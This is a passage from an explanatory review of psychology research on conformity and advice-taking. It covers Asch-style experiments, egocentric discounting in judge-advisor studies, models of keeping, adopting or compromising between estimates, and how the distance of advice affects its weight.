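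This result matters for judge-advisor experiments, in which people normally give an initial estimate before they see the advice. Giving that estimate may make them move less than they would if they saw the advice first.

Asch's interviews also suggest that most of the students who yielded had not come to see the lines differently, though a few insisted that the wrong line had looked right at the time. When Asch explained the experiment and showed the lines again, all the students who had yielded matched them correctly. Sherif's participants, by contrast, kept the group's standard when they were alone. The comparison is not quite fair, because Asch had already told his students that the majority was wrong, while nobody had corrected Sherif's participants.

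### A replication, with and without pay

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 people recruited at the University of Bern. Each sat with five people who worked for the experimenters and gave wrong answers on six of the ten line comparisons. Participants who were not rewarded for accuracy gave wrong answers 33% of the time, close to Asch's 36.8% and somewhat above the 25% average that Franzen and Mader cite from a 1996 analysis of 44 close replications.

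Other participants received money for correct answers, and their error rate was 25%. According to *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, they received one Swiss franc per correct answer, on top of 20 francs for taking part. So even a small payment reduced errors by about a quarter, and a larger one might have reduced them more. But many people still gave wrong answers, even though they earned less by doing so.

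Earlier studies disagree about how pay affects conformity, and Franzen and Mader call the evidence inconclusive. Much of the disagreement makes sense if payment makes people care more about being right, because they would then trust their own eyes when they can see the answer but may follow others when they can't. In one experiment Franzen and Mader describe, payment roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a difficult one. In another, 391 people answered trivia questions after seeing the most popular answer, and payment made them choose that answer more often.

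This explanation does not fit every result. Franzen and Mader also cite a study in which individual payments reduced conformity in predictions of stock prices, which are hard to judge.

In a separate part of their experiment, Franzen and Mader asked political questions, such as whether the Swiss federal government should have more power, and found a conformity rate of 38%. This shows that the effect extends beyond judging lines, but because these questions have no correct answer, it is harder to say whether following the group was a mistake.

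### Are people conformists?

About 75% of the students in Asch's experiment yielded to the majority at least once, and 95% defied it at least once. Many accounts emphasise the first figure. The British Psychological Society describes a review by Griggs of 20 textbooks, in which 16 gave the first figure and none gave the second. Fourteen reported the share of answers that followed the majority, but only one reported the larger share that did not.

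The share of all answers that were correct is a better measure of how conformist people are than either "at least once" figure, because both of those tend to rise with the number of trials. Almost two thirds of all answers were correct. Asch concluded that what the students could see influenced them more than the majority did. He still thought it "a matter of concern" that intelligent young people would deny what they saw, and the comparison with the control group supports him, because the majority raised the error rate from under 1% to more than a third.

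Some of the yielding may also have been reasonable. People judging these lines alone almost never made a mistake, so seven honest people would hardly ever make the same one. Students who trusted the others had some reason to suspect that their own eyesight was bad or that they had misunderstood the task. Asch asked 54 students about this, and 70% said that the others had made them doubt their own accuracy. But students made far fewer errors when they wrote their answers, which suggests that doubt was not the main reason for yielding.

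Some students conformed more often than others, and most were consistent within a session. When Asch compared the two halves of each session, 82% of the students stayed in the same category, making either two or fewer errors in each half or three or more in each. He could not tell whether this reflected a lasting trait or a wish to stick with an early choice. Franzen and Mader looked for such traits by measuring intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad dimensions of personality. Only openness to experience was convincingly related to how often people went along with the group.

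## One stranger's estimate: Yaniv's history-date experiments

People who disagree with a group face to face may change their answers to avoid friction. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, tested how far people move without that pressure by showing students one anonymous student's answer at a time on a computer and paying them for accuracy. On average, they moved about a quarter of the way toward the stranger's answer, although the strangers were about as accurate as they were.

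### Fifteen dates

Thirty undergraduates estimated the years of 15 events from the last 300 years. They then went through all 15 questions again, with their earlier answer shown on the screen next to an advisor's, and gave a final answer to each. In the sample question, about the opening of the Suez Canal, the student's first answer is 1905 and "advisor K" has answered 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so the midpoint of the two answers is off by less than two years. A student who moved 27% of the way toward the advisor's answer would say 1885 and miss by 16 years.

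The computer drew each piece of advice at random from 50 answers that similar students had given in an earlier study. Each question had a different advisor, and the students were not told the right answers during the experiment, so they could not find out how good the advice was. They earned one shekel, about $0.30, for every final answer with a smaller-than-average error.

The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Researchers call this egocentric discounting, which means giving your own estimate more weight than an equally reliable one from someone else. If anything, the advisors were slightly more reliable, since their answers were off by 49.6 years on average and the students' first answers by 56.2.

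Few weights were close to the mean of 0.27. After rounding to one decimal, 58% were between 0 and 0.3, 20% were between 0.4 and 0.6, and 22% were between 0.7 and 1. Even if every weight in the two upper groups were as low as rounding allows (0.35 or 0.65), the rest would have to average just under 0.10 to produce that mean, which leaves little room for moves of 20% or 30%. So on most questions the students seem to have kept their first answer or barely changed it, and on about one question in five they moved most or all of the way to the advisor's answer.

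The advice still reduced their average error by a fifth, from 56.2 to 44.8 years. Copying the advisor every time would have left an error of 49.6 years, and adopting the advice on a random 27% of the questions would have left about 54.4 years. So the students must have gained by compromising on some questions, by recognising when the advisor was closer to the truth, or both.

Students who knew less moved further toward the advice. Yaniv split the group in half by the accuracy of their first answers. The more accurate half, with an average error of 46.3 years, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, and the less accurate half, with an average error of 66.0 years, gave it 0.33. The less accurate half was right to give the advice more weight, but both weights look too small. If we treat these average errors as typical errors and put them into the formula for the best weight, the two halves should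 have used about 0.47 and 0.64. These estimates are rough, partly because some students were in their half by luck.

Yaniv instead used the right answers to work out the best weight for each question. These weights averaged 0.44, probably lower than the formula suggests because this method counts every question equally, while the formula is most sensitive to large errors. By this standard the students' weights were 0.17 too low. Adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the error from 38.9 to 37.8 years in the more accurate half and from 50.7 to 48.1 in the other, a difference that could easily be chance. The students discounted the advice but lost little accuracy, because a modest move toward the advice already gives most of the improvement.

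An earlier experiment found a shift of similar size. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave people a little, some or a lot of training in making judgments from cues, and then offered them advice. According to Yaniv, participants shifted 20% to 30% of the way toward the advice.

Harvey and Fischer thought that people had three reasons for moving toward an advisor's answer. All the judges took more advice from advisors with more experience than themselves, by an amount that depended on the difference in experience, which suggests that they wanted to be accurate. But even experienced judges took some advice from novices, and seemed reluctant to reject help completely. Experienced judges also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, perhaps to share responsibility for a costly mistake. If people move partly out of courtesy or to share the blame, they trust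 the advice less than a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 suggests.

### Near and far advice

Research on persuasion gave Yaniv a reason to expect that people would discount advice more when it was further from their own opinion. In a 1966 experiment by Bochner and Insko, people who thought that a person needs seven or eight hours of sleep a night read a message recommending between zero and eight hours. The lower the number, the smaller the fraction of the way they moved toward it.

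In Study 2, 48 students dated 24 events. For each question, the computer sorted 120 earlier answers by their distance from the student's own and gave as advice one that was fairly near, one in the middle or one near the far end. These were 24, 50 and 94 years away on average. In Study 3, which had 76 students, the computer made up the advice by moving the student's own answer a fixed number of years earlier or later. Near advice was 15 to 20 years away, intermediate advice 40 to 45, and far advice 70 to 75. Yaniv again split each group of students in half by the accuracy of their first answers. The table gives the mean weights of advice and the average errors in years.

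| Judges | Near | Intermediate | Far | Error before advice | Error after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, more accurate half | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 35 | 33 |
| Study 2, less accurate half | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 64 | 47 |
| Study 3, more accurate half | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 52 | 49 |
| Study 3, less accurate half | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 81 | 79 |

The more accurate students gave less weight to advice the further it was from their own answers. The less accurate students in Study 2 weighted the advice about equally with their own answers at every distance, so egocentric discounting is not universal even in these experiments. Yaniv suggests that when the advice is distant, someone who knows a lot concludes that the advisor is wrong, while someone who knows little concludes "I guess I am wrong". Both conclusions are sensible, because an answer 94 years away is probably bad if the student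 is usually off by 35 years, but a student who is usually off by 64 can't be so sure.

The less accurate students in Study 3 did discount the made-up advice, though. Other experimenters have also found different effects of distance. Schultze and colleagues' students, for example, mostly ignored the advice closest to their own estimates.

The advice in Study 3 hardly improved accuracy, because the computer had built it from the student's own answer, with half of it pointing toward the truth and half pointing away. The students could partly tell the difference. Averaged over the three distances, the more accurate half of the students gave a weight of 0.31 to advice that pointed toward the truth and 0.23 to advice that pointed away. The less accurate half gave weights of 0.37 and 0.32. This modestly supports Kelly's view that people have some ability to tell when they are the one who has made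 the mistake.

### Knowing your own reasons

Yaniv attributes egocentric discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own answer but not for the advisor's. If you said 1905, you may remember a picture of steamships or part of a history lesson, but you have only a number from advisor K. If people weight an answer by the evidence they can think of for it, they will favour their own, and people who know more will favour their own more strongly. This also explains why students gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the truth, since they could probably remember more evidence for it.

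Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, tested this by having people make estimates from a set of cues and then revise them without seeing the cues. Removing the cues did not reduce the discounting, as it should have if the cues were what made people trust their own estimates. People also often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's estimates.

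This is evidence against the explanation, but it isn't decisive, because people can forget their reasons and still remember that they had good ones.

Thinking about the other person's reasons may even increase discounting. In an online discussion called *Decision-making for a social world*, one researcher described a then-unpublished experiment in which people explicitly asked to consider a peer's reasons gave the peer's estimate less weight than before, because they thought those reasons were worse than their own. However, these people had to imagine the peer's reasons. People discount less when judge and advisor can exchange arguments, according to the review of earlier work in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*.

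### Swapping the labels

That paper, by Trouche and colleagues, also reports four experiments that tested the explanation more directly, by changing which answer people believed was theirs. American adults estimated life expectancy in eight countries online, and later saw their answers again next to another participant's. In the first experiment, the computer changed the answers shown for one question. A participant who had answered 72, for example, would read that they had answered 67 and that someone else had answered 72, so their own answer now appeared as advice. If people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answer, they should have favoured the 72.

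Participants favoured the 67. Among the 76 who did not notice the swap, the mean weight on the supposed advice was 0.39, higher than the 0.23 on ordinary questions but still below 0.5.

Trouche and colleagues suspected that the weight rose because the supposed advice was familiar. People tend to believe statements they have seen before, and the participants had entered that number themselves a few minutes earlier. In the second experiment, the computer therefore swapped a participant's answers to two questions, so that both numbers were familiar. In the third, it also lowered both numbers by one, so that neither exactly matched a number the participant had entered. In the fourth, participants had to answer as quickly as possible. The mean weights of advice were as follows.

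| Experiment | Ordinary questions | Swapped questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented answer labelled as one's own | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Both numbers familiar | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Both numbers lowered by one | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Quick answers | 0.16 | 0.22 |

In every version, people favoured the number they thought was theirs. Their actual reasons cannot explain this, because those reasons supported the other number.

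Participants may still have thought up new reasons for whatever answer they saw under their own name. The experiment with quick answers was meant to test this, since people in a hurry should have less time to invent reasons. The hurried participants discounted the advice just as much, and those who took longer did not discount it more. But they took 5.4 seconds per answer, compared with 6.3 in an earlier experiment, and it doesn't take long to think "that sounds about right for Brazil". I doubt that the time pressure prevented much of this reasoning.

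The swaps do not entirely rule out an effect of real reasons. The weights were higher on swapped questions than on ordinary ones, and the difference was clear in three of the four experiments. Familiarity may be the cause, but participants may also have partly remembered why they gave the number. Between 16% and 32% of participants said they had noticed a swap, and Trouche and colleagues left them out of the analysis. People who remember their reasons for an answer are probably the most likely to notice that it has changed, so the remaining participants may be those for whom reasons mattered least.

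Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Harvey and Harries in which judges combined four forecasts, one of which was sometimes their own. The judges gave extra weight to a forecast that really was their own, and also to one that the experimenters merely told them was theirs.

### Thinking that you know better

People might favour any answer labelled as their own because they think they are better at the task than others. Soll and Mannes asked participants to rate their own ability and the advisor's, and found that they did overrate themselves. But participants still discounted advice when the analysis accounted for these ratings, so overrating explains only part of the discounting.

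Yaniv rejects this explanation for a different reason: people who know less, or who receive better advice, give the advice more weight. That argument seems weak, because someone can believe they are better than most people at dating events and still realise that they know nothing about the Suez Canal.

Trouche and colleagues found no link between how accurate people were and how much they discounted advice. They take this as evidence against the idea that people discount advice because they feel superior, since more accurate people tend to have a higher opinion of their ability. But the result also conflicts with Yaniv's finding that more accurate students discounted more in all three studies.

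People may also think their own answer is better without thinking they are more able. Liberman, Minson and colleagues (2012), in *Naïve realism and capturing the "wisdom of dyads"*, found that people working in pairs saw their own estimates as more "objective" than their partner's. Someone who sees their estimates this way could rate both people as equally able and still prefer their own answer every time, which might be why ratings of ability explain so little.

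### Hiding the question

People are much better at using other people's estimates when they have no opinion of their own. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, asked 67 students how many calories 20 foods contained. About half saw each food's name, gave an estimate, and then saw five other students' estimates before giving a final answer. The rest saw a letter instead of the name, as in "one serving of K", and six estimates by people who had known what the food was.

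The students who saw only a letter, and so did not know which food they were estimating, had an average error of 66.0 calories, compared with 76.2 for those who knew. The students who knew the food were more confident, and they kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Although they had six estimates to work with, they were only about as accurate as an average of two. Averaging all six would have reduced the error to about 55 calories.

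In a second study, nobody had to give a first estimate, and the errors were almost the same as before, at 66.1 calories when the food was hidden and 76.0 when it was named. Deutsch and Gerard's results had suggested that people might cling to an answer because they have written it down. In this study, knowing the question was enough to make people use the estimates badly.

In the third study, students estimated a food's calories from five other estimates, without knowing what the food was. They then learned its name and could change their answer, which they did about 80% of the time. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their average error barely changed, going from 63.9 to 66.2 calories. They still did better than students who had known the food from the start, whose error was 78.2. People's own opinions seem to do less harm if they form them after considering everyone else's.

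These results also bear on anchoring, the tendency of a number that people have just considered to pull their later estimates toward it. Someone's first answer could act as an anchor, but students in the second study had not given one. They may still have had a number in mind. Being first on the list does not explain the effect either, because students who saw only a letter chose the first number listed just 12.3% of the time. In the experiments with swapped labels, both numbers were on the screen, so anchoring could explain the results only if a number acted as an anchor just when people thought it was theirs.

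Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel take their results as support for the idea that people favour answers whose reasons they know. The results also fit the alternatives, because a student who does not know what "K" is lacks both reasons for an answer and an answer of their own to consider superior.

### Fear of being misled

Advisors outside the laboratory may be careless, or may want something from you. Trouche and colleagues propose that people have therefore evolved to discount what others tell them unless they have a reason to trust it, such as a good argument or the advisor's evident expertise. On this view, discounting is a sensible habit that makes people somewhat less accurate in experiments where nobody is trying to fool them.

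Suspicion can reduce the weight people give to advice. In an experiment in the thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, participants dated events with the help of two advisors. They were told that one would give the best advice they could, and that the other "might sometimes try to direct you away from the correct answer". In fact, the computer generated both advisors' advice in the same way. Participants rated the honesty of each piece of advice before using it. For advice they rated as honest, the mean weight was 0.67 for the trusted advisor and 0.48 for the suspect one. In a second experiment, with a new advisor on every question, the mean weight was 0.55 for advisors from a trusted group and 0.44 for advisors from a suspect one.

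Participants gave the trusted advisors more than half the weight, so discounting seems to disappear when people are explicitly assured that an advisor is honest. But these figures leave out all the advice that participants doubted. The first experiment also had usable data from only 17 participants, and according to the chapter, people generally take a lot of advice on this difficult task.

It is less clear that people are suspicious in ordinary experiments. Yaniv's students knew that the advice came from other students in similar studies, who had no obvious reason to mislead them. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) points out that participants usually see answers that the other person may never have meant for them. If people were on guard against manipulation, they should trust such answers more than deliberate advice. But in one experiment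 the paper cites, people were more likely to follow a predecessor's advice than to copy what the predecessor did.

The most recent test also found no sign of mistrust. In *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026), 240 British adults learned how well two crops paid, either by growing the crops themselves or by copying other players. They then chose repeatedly between the crop they thought was better and a guaranteed payment. People who had learned from others were not significantly more likely to take the guaranteed payment. This may not tell us much about advice, though, because the participants saw what the other players earned. They did not have to rely on anyone's opinion, so they had little to be suspicious of.

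### What no single explanation covers

Morin and colleagues reviewed experiments with five kinds of task and found 45 studies in which people gave too little weight to information from others, and four in which they gave it too much. People discounted advice in at least one condition of each of the 40 advice experiments they list. The true balance is probably less lopsided, because they looked for studies that reported discounting and left out some that could have found it but did not mention it.

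The other tasks help to rule out some explanations for why people discount others' answers. In several experiments, people learned efficiently from the results of their own choices but neglected what others had chosen, so they are not simply stubborn. Nor do they discount others only because they put more effort into their own answers. In one task, the experimenter secretly picks one of two urns with different mixtures of coloured balls. Each person sees one ball from the urn, hears the guesses of everyone before them, and guesses which urn it is. People rely too much on their own ball, even though seeing it takes no more effort than hearing a guess.

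Experiments have found discounting in Japan and China, among herders in the Andes, and among executives of 24 nationalities. Morin and colleagues cite these findings against researchers who attribute discounting to Western individualism. Culture may affect how much people discount, but the evidence is mixed.

Another explanation starts from the fact that copying is only useful if some people find things out for themselves. If everyone copies, they may all copy something out of date. A population should therefore settle into a mix of people who explore and people who copy. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* presents a model in which people who stick to their own information are less accurate but gain influence because others want to listen to them. This could explain why people differ so much in how far they move. But Morin and colleagues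 ask why so few people copy heavily enough to balance those who discount others' answers, and why anyone would worry that others copy too much when most people copy too little.

Age differences are another problem for Yaniv's explanation. In a perceptual task in *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds weighted their own estimate and another person's about equally, while twenty-year-olds gave the other person's a weight of only about 0.2. Ten-year-olds, like adults, know their own reasons but not other people's, so if Yaniv's explanation were enough alone, they should discount other people's estimates too. Perhaps children learn to be wary of what others tell them, or learn, as they get better at such tasks, that their own answers are usually worth keeping.

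## Averaging or choosing: Soll and Larrick's experiments

Yaniv's students gave advice an average weight of 0.27, but on most questions they seem to have either hardly moved or moved most of the way to the advice. An average of about 0.3 therefore does not necessarily describe anyone's usual response.

Suppose people keep their first answer 40% of the time, adopt the other person's answer 10% of the time, and compromise the other 50% of the time, with an average weight of 0.4 when they do. The overall average is

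0.40 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30

People who respond like this gain less accuracy from advice than people who move 30% of the way every time. If the two people are equally reliable, their errors are independent, and the judge can't tell whose answer is closer to the truth, then keeping one's own answer and adopting the other person's both give the same error variance as a single estimate. A compromise that puts a weight of 0.4 on the advice reduces that variance to 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The mixture of keeping, adopting and compromising leaves 76% on average, compared with 58% for someone who always moves 30%.

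### How often people choose

Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, whose PAR model compares averaging estimates with choosing one, also studied whether people average or choose. Their 2009 paper, *Strategies for revising judgment*, reports four experiments. Schultze and Chen mention one of the tasks, in which participants predicted the average salaries of graduates from American business schools.

According to Bednarik and Schultze, the judges in these experiments chose one of the two estimates in close to 50% of cases and averaged them in about 20%. In the rest, a little over 30%, they used some other weight. A graph of the weights looks like a W, with peaks at 0, 0.5 and 1.

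Soll and Larrick found that most of their participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Choosing works only for a judge who usually recognises the better answer. If two equally reliable people make independent, normally distributed errors, the mean squared error is 36% of one person's error variance for the answer closer to the truth, 164% for the other answer, and 50% for their average. A judge who picks the closer answer on a fraction q of the questions has a mean squared error of about 1.64 − 1.27q times that variance, so choosing matches averaging only when q is about 0.89. A lower rate would be enough if the judge's mistakes came mostly on questions where the two answers were about equally good.

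People often choose one estimate even though they are able to average. Soll and Mannes's participants averaged other people's estimates but often ignored advice about their own, although they received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgments in both cases. A mistaken belief may also contribute. In earlier experiments, Larrick and Soll found that many people think the average of two estimates is no more accurate than the two people are on average, which is false whenever the estimates fall on different sides of the truth. But that belief should also discourage people from averaging other people's estimates, so it can't explain why they treat their own differently.

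### Fewer choices, but not few

Choosing was less common when people could see how much information each estimate was based on. In Schultze and Chen's second study, 149 German and 142 Chinese students estimated the rainfall of 12 regions. The student and the simulated advisor each had either three or six equally precise measurements, and the student knew both numbers. The best weight of advice was therefore one third, one half or two thirds, so choosing one estimate was never best. The German students still did so on 29% of trials and the Chinese students on 27%.

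The mean weight was 0.37 in Germany and 0.44 in China. Schultze and Chen attribute most of this difference to how often the students used each response. The German students most often ignored the advice, while the Chinese students most often averaged it with their own estimate.

An earlier comparison of French and Japanese students by Mercier and colleagues also found a higher average weight in the Asian sample, but this was because the Japanese students adopted the advice more often. Schultze and Chen point out that some questions, such as the year in which Marilyn Monroe died, were probably harder for the Japanese students, and that their first estimates were much less accurate. Someone who has no idea of the answer has a good reason to adopt another person's. So of the two Asian samples, only the Chinese students' averaging looks like a preference for compromise.

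Molleman, Kanngiesser and van den Bos (2019), in *Social information use in adolescents*, report all three responses among 11- to 15-year-olds in Pune, India. In each of ten rounds, the adolescents saw a picture of 50 to 60 animals for six seconds, estimated the number, and then saw an estimate by an unknown student or adult. They kept their own estimate in 27% of the rounds, compromised in 51% and adopted the other estimate in 18%.

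On average, the adolescents moved 43.7% of the way toward a student's estimate and 47.5% toward an adult's. These figures and the shares of the three responses imply that when they compromised, they moved about halfway on average. They discounted other people's estimates mainly because they kept their own more often than they adopted the other person's. When the estimate came from an adult, they adopted it more often and kept their own less often.

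Molleman and colleagues note that adults in earlier studies copied much less often, and in their own sample older adolescents copied less than younger ones. They could not tell how much of the high rate of copying was due to age and how much to culture.

### The dual hurdle model

Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, present a model that analyses these responses separately. Mark Himmelstein published it in the same year under the name "dual hurdle model". It divides each revision into two steps. The judge first decides whether to keep, adopt or compromise, and only a judge who compromises then picks a weight between 0 and 1. In their example, a judge who says 150, sees 163 and answers 155 has decided to compromise and then picked a weight of 0.38.

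For the first step, the model gives keeping a score of k and adopting a score of a, while compromising always has a score of 0. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

- P(keep) = eᵏ / (1 + eᵏ + eᵃ)
- P(adopt) = eᵃ / (1 + eᵏ + eᵃ)
- P(compromise) = 1 / (1 + eᵏ + eᵃ)

The term eᵏ is the probability that the judge keeps divided by the probability that the judge compromises, and eᵃ is the same ratio for adopting. In the invented mixture of 40% keep, 10% adopt and 50% compromise, these ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, so the probability of a compromise is 1/(1 + 0.8 + 0.2), or 0.5. The scores k and a can depend on anything the researcher has recorded about the trial, such as the advisor's skill or the distance between the two estimates.

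For the second step, the model draws the weight from a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values between 0 and 1. One number sets the mean of the curve and another, the precision, sets how closely the weights cluster around it. If the mean is 0.4, a precision of 5 gives a standard deviation of 0.20, and a precision of 50 gives 0.07. These two numbers can also depend on the features of the trial. The overall average weight is then

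P(adopt) + P(compromise) × mean weight of a compromise

Separating the steps is useful because the same rise in the average weight can have different effects on accuracy. The table shows three ways to raise the average weight in the invented mixture from 0.30 to 0.40. It again assumes that people are equally reliable and can't tell whose answer is better, and it gives every compromise the same weight.

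| Change | Keep | Adopt | Compromise | Weight of a compromise | Average weight | Error variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.30 | 76% |
| Compromise instead of keeping | 15% | 10% | 75% | 0.4 | 0.40 | 64% |
| Adopt instead of keeping | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 0.40 | 76% |
| Move further when compromising | 40% | 10% | 50% | 0.6 | 0.40 | 76% |

Only the extra compromises improve accuracy. People who adopt more often just exchange their own errors for someone else's, and weights of 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from the best weight of 0.5. If an experiment reports only the average weight, all three changes look like the same reduction in egocentric discounting.

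Himmelstein and Budescu used the model to reanalyse earlier experiments, including a set by Logg and colleagues that had found that people give more weight to advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. The reanalysis traced this effect to the first step. People were more likely to adopt an answer if it was labelled as an algorithm's, but the label did not account for how far they moved when they compromised. Adopting the algorithm's answer more often makes people more accurate only if the algorithm is more accurate than they are.

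Himmelstein and Budescu call the first step "low effort" and the second "high effort". This seems plausible, but weights alone do not measure effort or show that people decide in two steps. Someone might settle on a small weight and then round the result back to their first answer, and the model would count this as a decision to keep that answer.

In 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, applied the same approach to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall and adoption was fairly rare, though their conference abstract gives no percentages. Responses differed greatly between studies and between participants, and in some studies people kept their own answer more often than they compromised.

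The apparent conflict between this result and Soll and Larrick's emphasis on choosing comes partly from how the strategies are grouped. Their judges chose one estimate in close to half of all cases and gave some weight to both in the rest. Choosing is the most common strategy if averaging and other weights count separately, but compromise is the most common if those two count together and keeping one's own estimate counts separately from adopting the other person's.

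The large differences between studies matter more than the ranking. Because of them, a typical weight of 0.3 may come mostly from small moves in one experiment and mostly from refusals to move in another.

### Three findings about distance

Looking at each response separately also helps to explain why researchers disagree about how distance affects the weight people give to advice. Yaniv found that people gave less weight to advice that was further from their own answer. Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, found that they gave it more. Schultze and colleagues found that people gave the most weight to advice at a moderate distance.

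| Experiments | Questions | Distances | As distance grows, the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yaniv | Dates of historical events | About 15 to 94 years on average | falls, except among the less accurate students in one study |
| Jayles and colleagues | Quantities that people know little about | Up to a factor of 1,000 and more | rises up to a factor of about 300 |
| Schultze and colleagues | Distances between capitals, calories in food | 5% to 150% of the first estimate | rises steeply, then falls slowly |

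In Schultze and colleagues' first experiment, the fitted curve rises steeply at first, peaks at a distance of roughly 50%, and has hardly fallen at 75%, the furthest distance they used. They found the same pattern when 31 students estimated calories and when 39 students estimated distances between capitals with advice up to 150% away.

They argue that Yaniv could not have seen such a curve because he used only three categories of distance. His far advice was almost four times as far away as his near advice, and any rise within the near category would have disappeared in its average. The categories might also have made students react differently to distance. To test this, Schultze and colleagues gave some of 104 students advice at many distances, in steps of 5%, and gave the others advice at only four. Both groups produced the same curve, so the categories probably did not change how Yaniv's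 students reacted.

Schultze and Chen found the curve again in their rainfall experiments, and a separate paper, *The Effect of Distance and External Cues on Advice Taking*, also reports it.

### Why near advice gets little weight

The rise at short distances seems to come mainly from people who ignore advice close to their own answer. In Schultze and colleagues' first experiment, students kept about 80% of their answers when the advice was 5% away. That share fell quickly as the distance grew and was roughly stable from 20% onward.

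A change like this can raise the average a lot by itself. Suppose people adopt the other person's answer 10% of the time and give it a weight of 0.4 whenever they compromise. If they keep their own answer 80% of the time, the average weight is 0.14. If they keep it only 20% of the time, the average is 0.38, even though they move no further when they compromise. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalyzed these experiments and attributed the low weight of near advice to people's decisions to keep their own answers, which supports this explanation.

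Jayles and colleagues saw the same change. As the distance between the two answers grew, people kept their own answer less often and compromised more often, while the share who adopted the other answer stayed the same.

Schultze and colleagues suggest that when a number is close enough to people's own, they treat it as the same answer and see no need to adjust. Rounding may also contribute. Suppose a student estimated 400 km and received advice 5% higher, or 420 km. Most students answered in round numbers. A student who rounded to the nearest 10 could compromise only by answering 410, and one who rounded to the nearest 50 couldn't compromise at all. Like Asch's students, who had only three lines to pick from, these students may have kept their answers partly because they had little room to compromise.

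People lose little accuracy by ignoring advice that is close to their own answer. If two equally reliable people make independent, normally distributed errors and their answers are a distance d apart, keeping one's own answer gives an expected squared error d²/4 higher than averaging. The difference is 625 km² when the advice is 50 km away and 62,500 km², a hundred times as much, when it is 500 km away. People who keep their answers mostly when the advice is near therefore lose much less accuracy than you would expect from their average weight. They also do better than the people in the invented mixture, who kept their answers regardless of distance.

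### Why far advice gets less weight in some experiments

The fact that people ignore advice close to their own estimate can't explain why, as advice gets further away, the weight they give it eventually falls in some experiments and keeps rising in others. Based on research on persuasion, Yaniv had predicted a fall. According to the theory behind that research, which Muzafer Sherif helped to develop after his experiments with the moving light, a message changes people's minds most when it differs moderately from their own view. A very different message should move them less, even in absolute terms.

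Schultze and colleagues found no such reversal. Their students moved more kilometres toward the advice the further away it was, even at a distance of 150%. They "discounted" far advice only in the sense that their moves did not grow quite as fast as the distance, which lowered the weight.

People may reject distant opinions more firmly when they can also see nearer ones. In Yaniv and Milyavsky's 2007 paper, *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, judges saw two, four or eight opinions and gave very little weight to those far from their own. A judge with only one advisor has no third opinion to suggest which of the two numbers is the outlier.

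The choice of scale explains some of the disagreement. Suppose someone starts at 100 and always moves 30% of the way toward the other answer on a logarithmic scale, the scale Jayles and colleagues use. If the other answer is 200, this person moves to 123, a weight of 0.23 on the linear scale. If the other answer is 10,000, the person moves to 398, a linear weight of only 0.03. A researcher using the linear scale would conclude that distant advice has almost no influence, although the person responded in the same way both times. When the other answer is lower than the person's first answer, the linear weight rises with distance.

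For Yaniv's dates, however, the scale makes almost no difference. Someone who starts at 1850 and moves 30% of the way on the logarithmic scale has a linear weight of 0.30 when the advice is 24 years later and 0.29 when it is 94 years later. The effect is small but not negligible in Schultze and colleagues' experiments, where the same 30% move gives a linear weight of 0.29 when the advice is 5% higher and 0.21 when it is 150% higher. All of their advice more than 75% away was higher than the student's estimate, so some of the drop in weight at the longest distances may come from the scale.

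The tasks probably matter more. The furthest advice in Schultze and colleagues' experiments differed from the student's answer by a factor of four, while participants in Jayles and colleagues' experiment gave more weight to other people's answers as the difference grew, up to a factor of about 300. Those participants answered 29 questions, some about astronomical quantities, and the answers to a single question could differ by several orders of magnitude. Someone who knows roughly how far Paris is from Vienna can dismiss an answer four times too high, but a person guessing an astronomical quantity has little reason to trust their own number over one 100 times larger.

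This fits one of Yaniv's studies, in which the less accurate half of his students did not give less weight to advice far from their own estimates. It does not fit his next study, in which the less accurate half did give such advice less weight, but the advice in that study was made up and hardly improved the students' accuracy.

Participants in Jayles and colleagues' experiment often received better advice than that. The researchers secretly added virtual participants who always gave the correct answer, in some sequences four for every human, and these answers affected the number that the next person saw. When that number was far from someone's estimate, it was often because the estimate was far from the truth. The human participants did not know about the virtual ones, but some may have noticed that the number looked more plausible than their own. This may partly explain why they were more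 willing to follow distant answers.

Differences in knowledge do not explain everything, though. In Schultze and Chen's second rainfall study, students knew how many measurements each estimate was based on, and all the measurements were equally precise. The best weight depended only on those numbers, so a large gap between a student's estimate and the advisor's was no reason to trust the advisor less. The students still gave less weight to advice far from their own estimate than to advice at a moderate distance.

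## Experts, novices and random numbers: the reliability of the source

People should move further toward the answers of more reliable advisors. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined judge-advisor experiments to find out what makes people take more or less advice. Across 129 samples with 17,296 people, the average weight of advice was 0.39.

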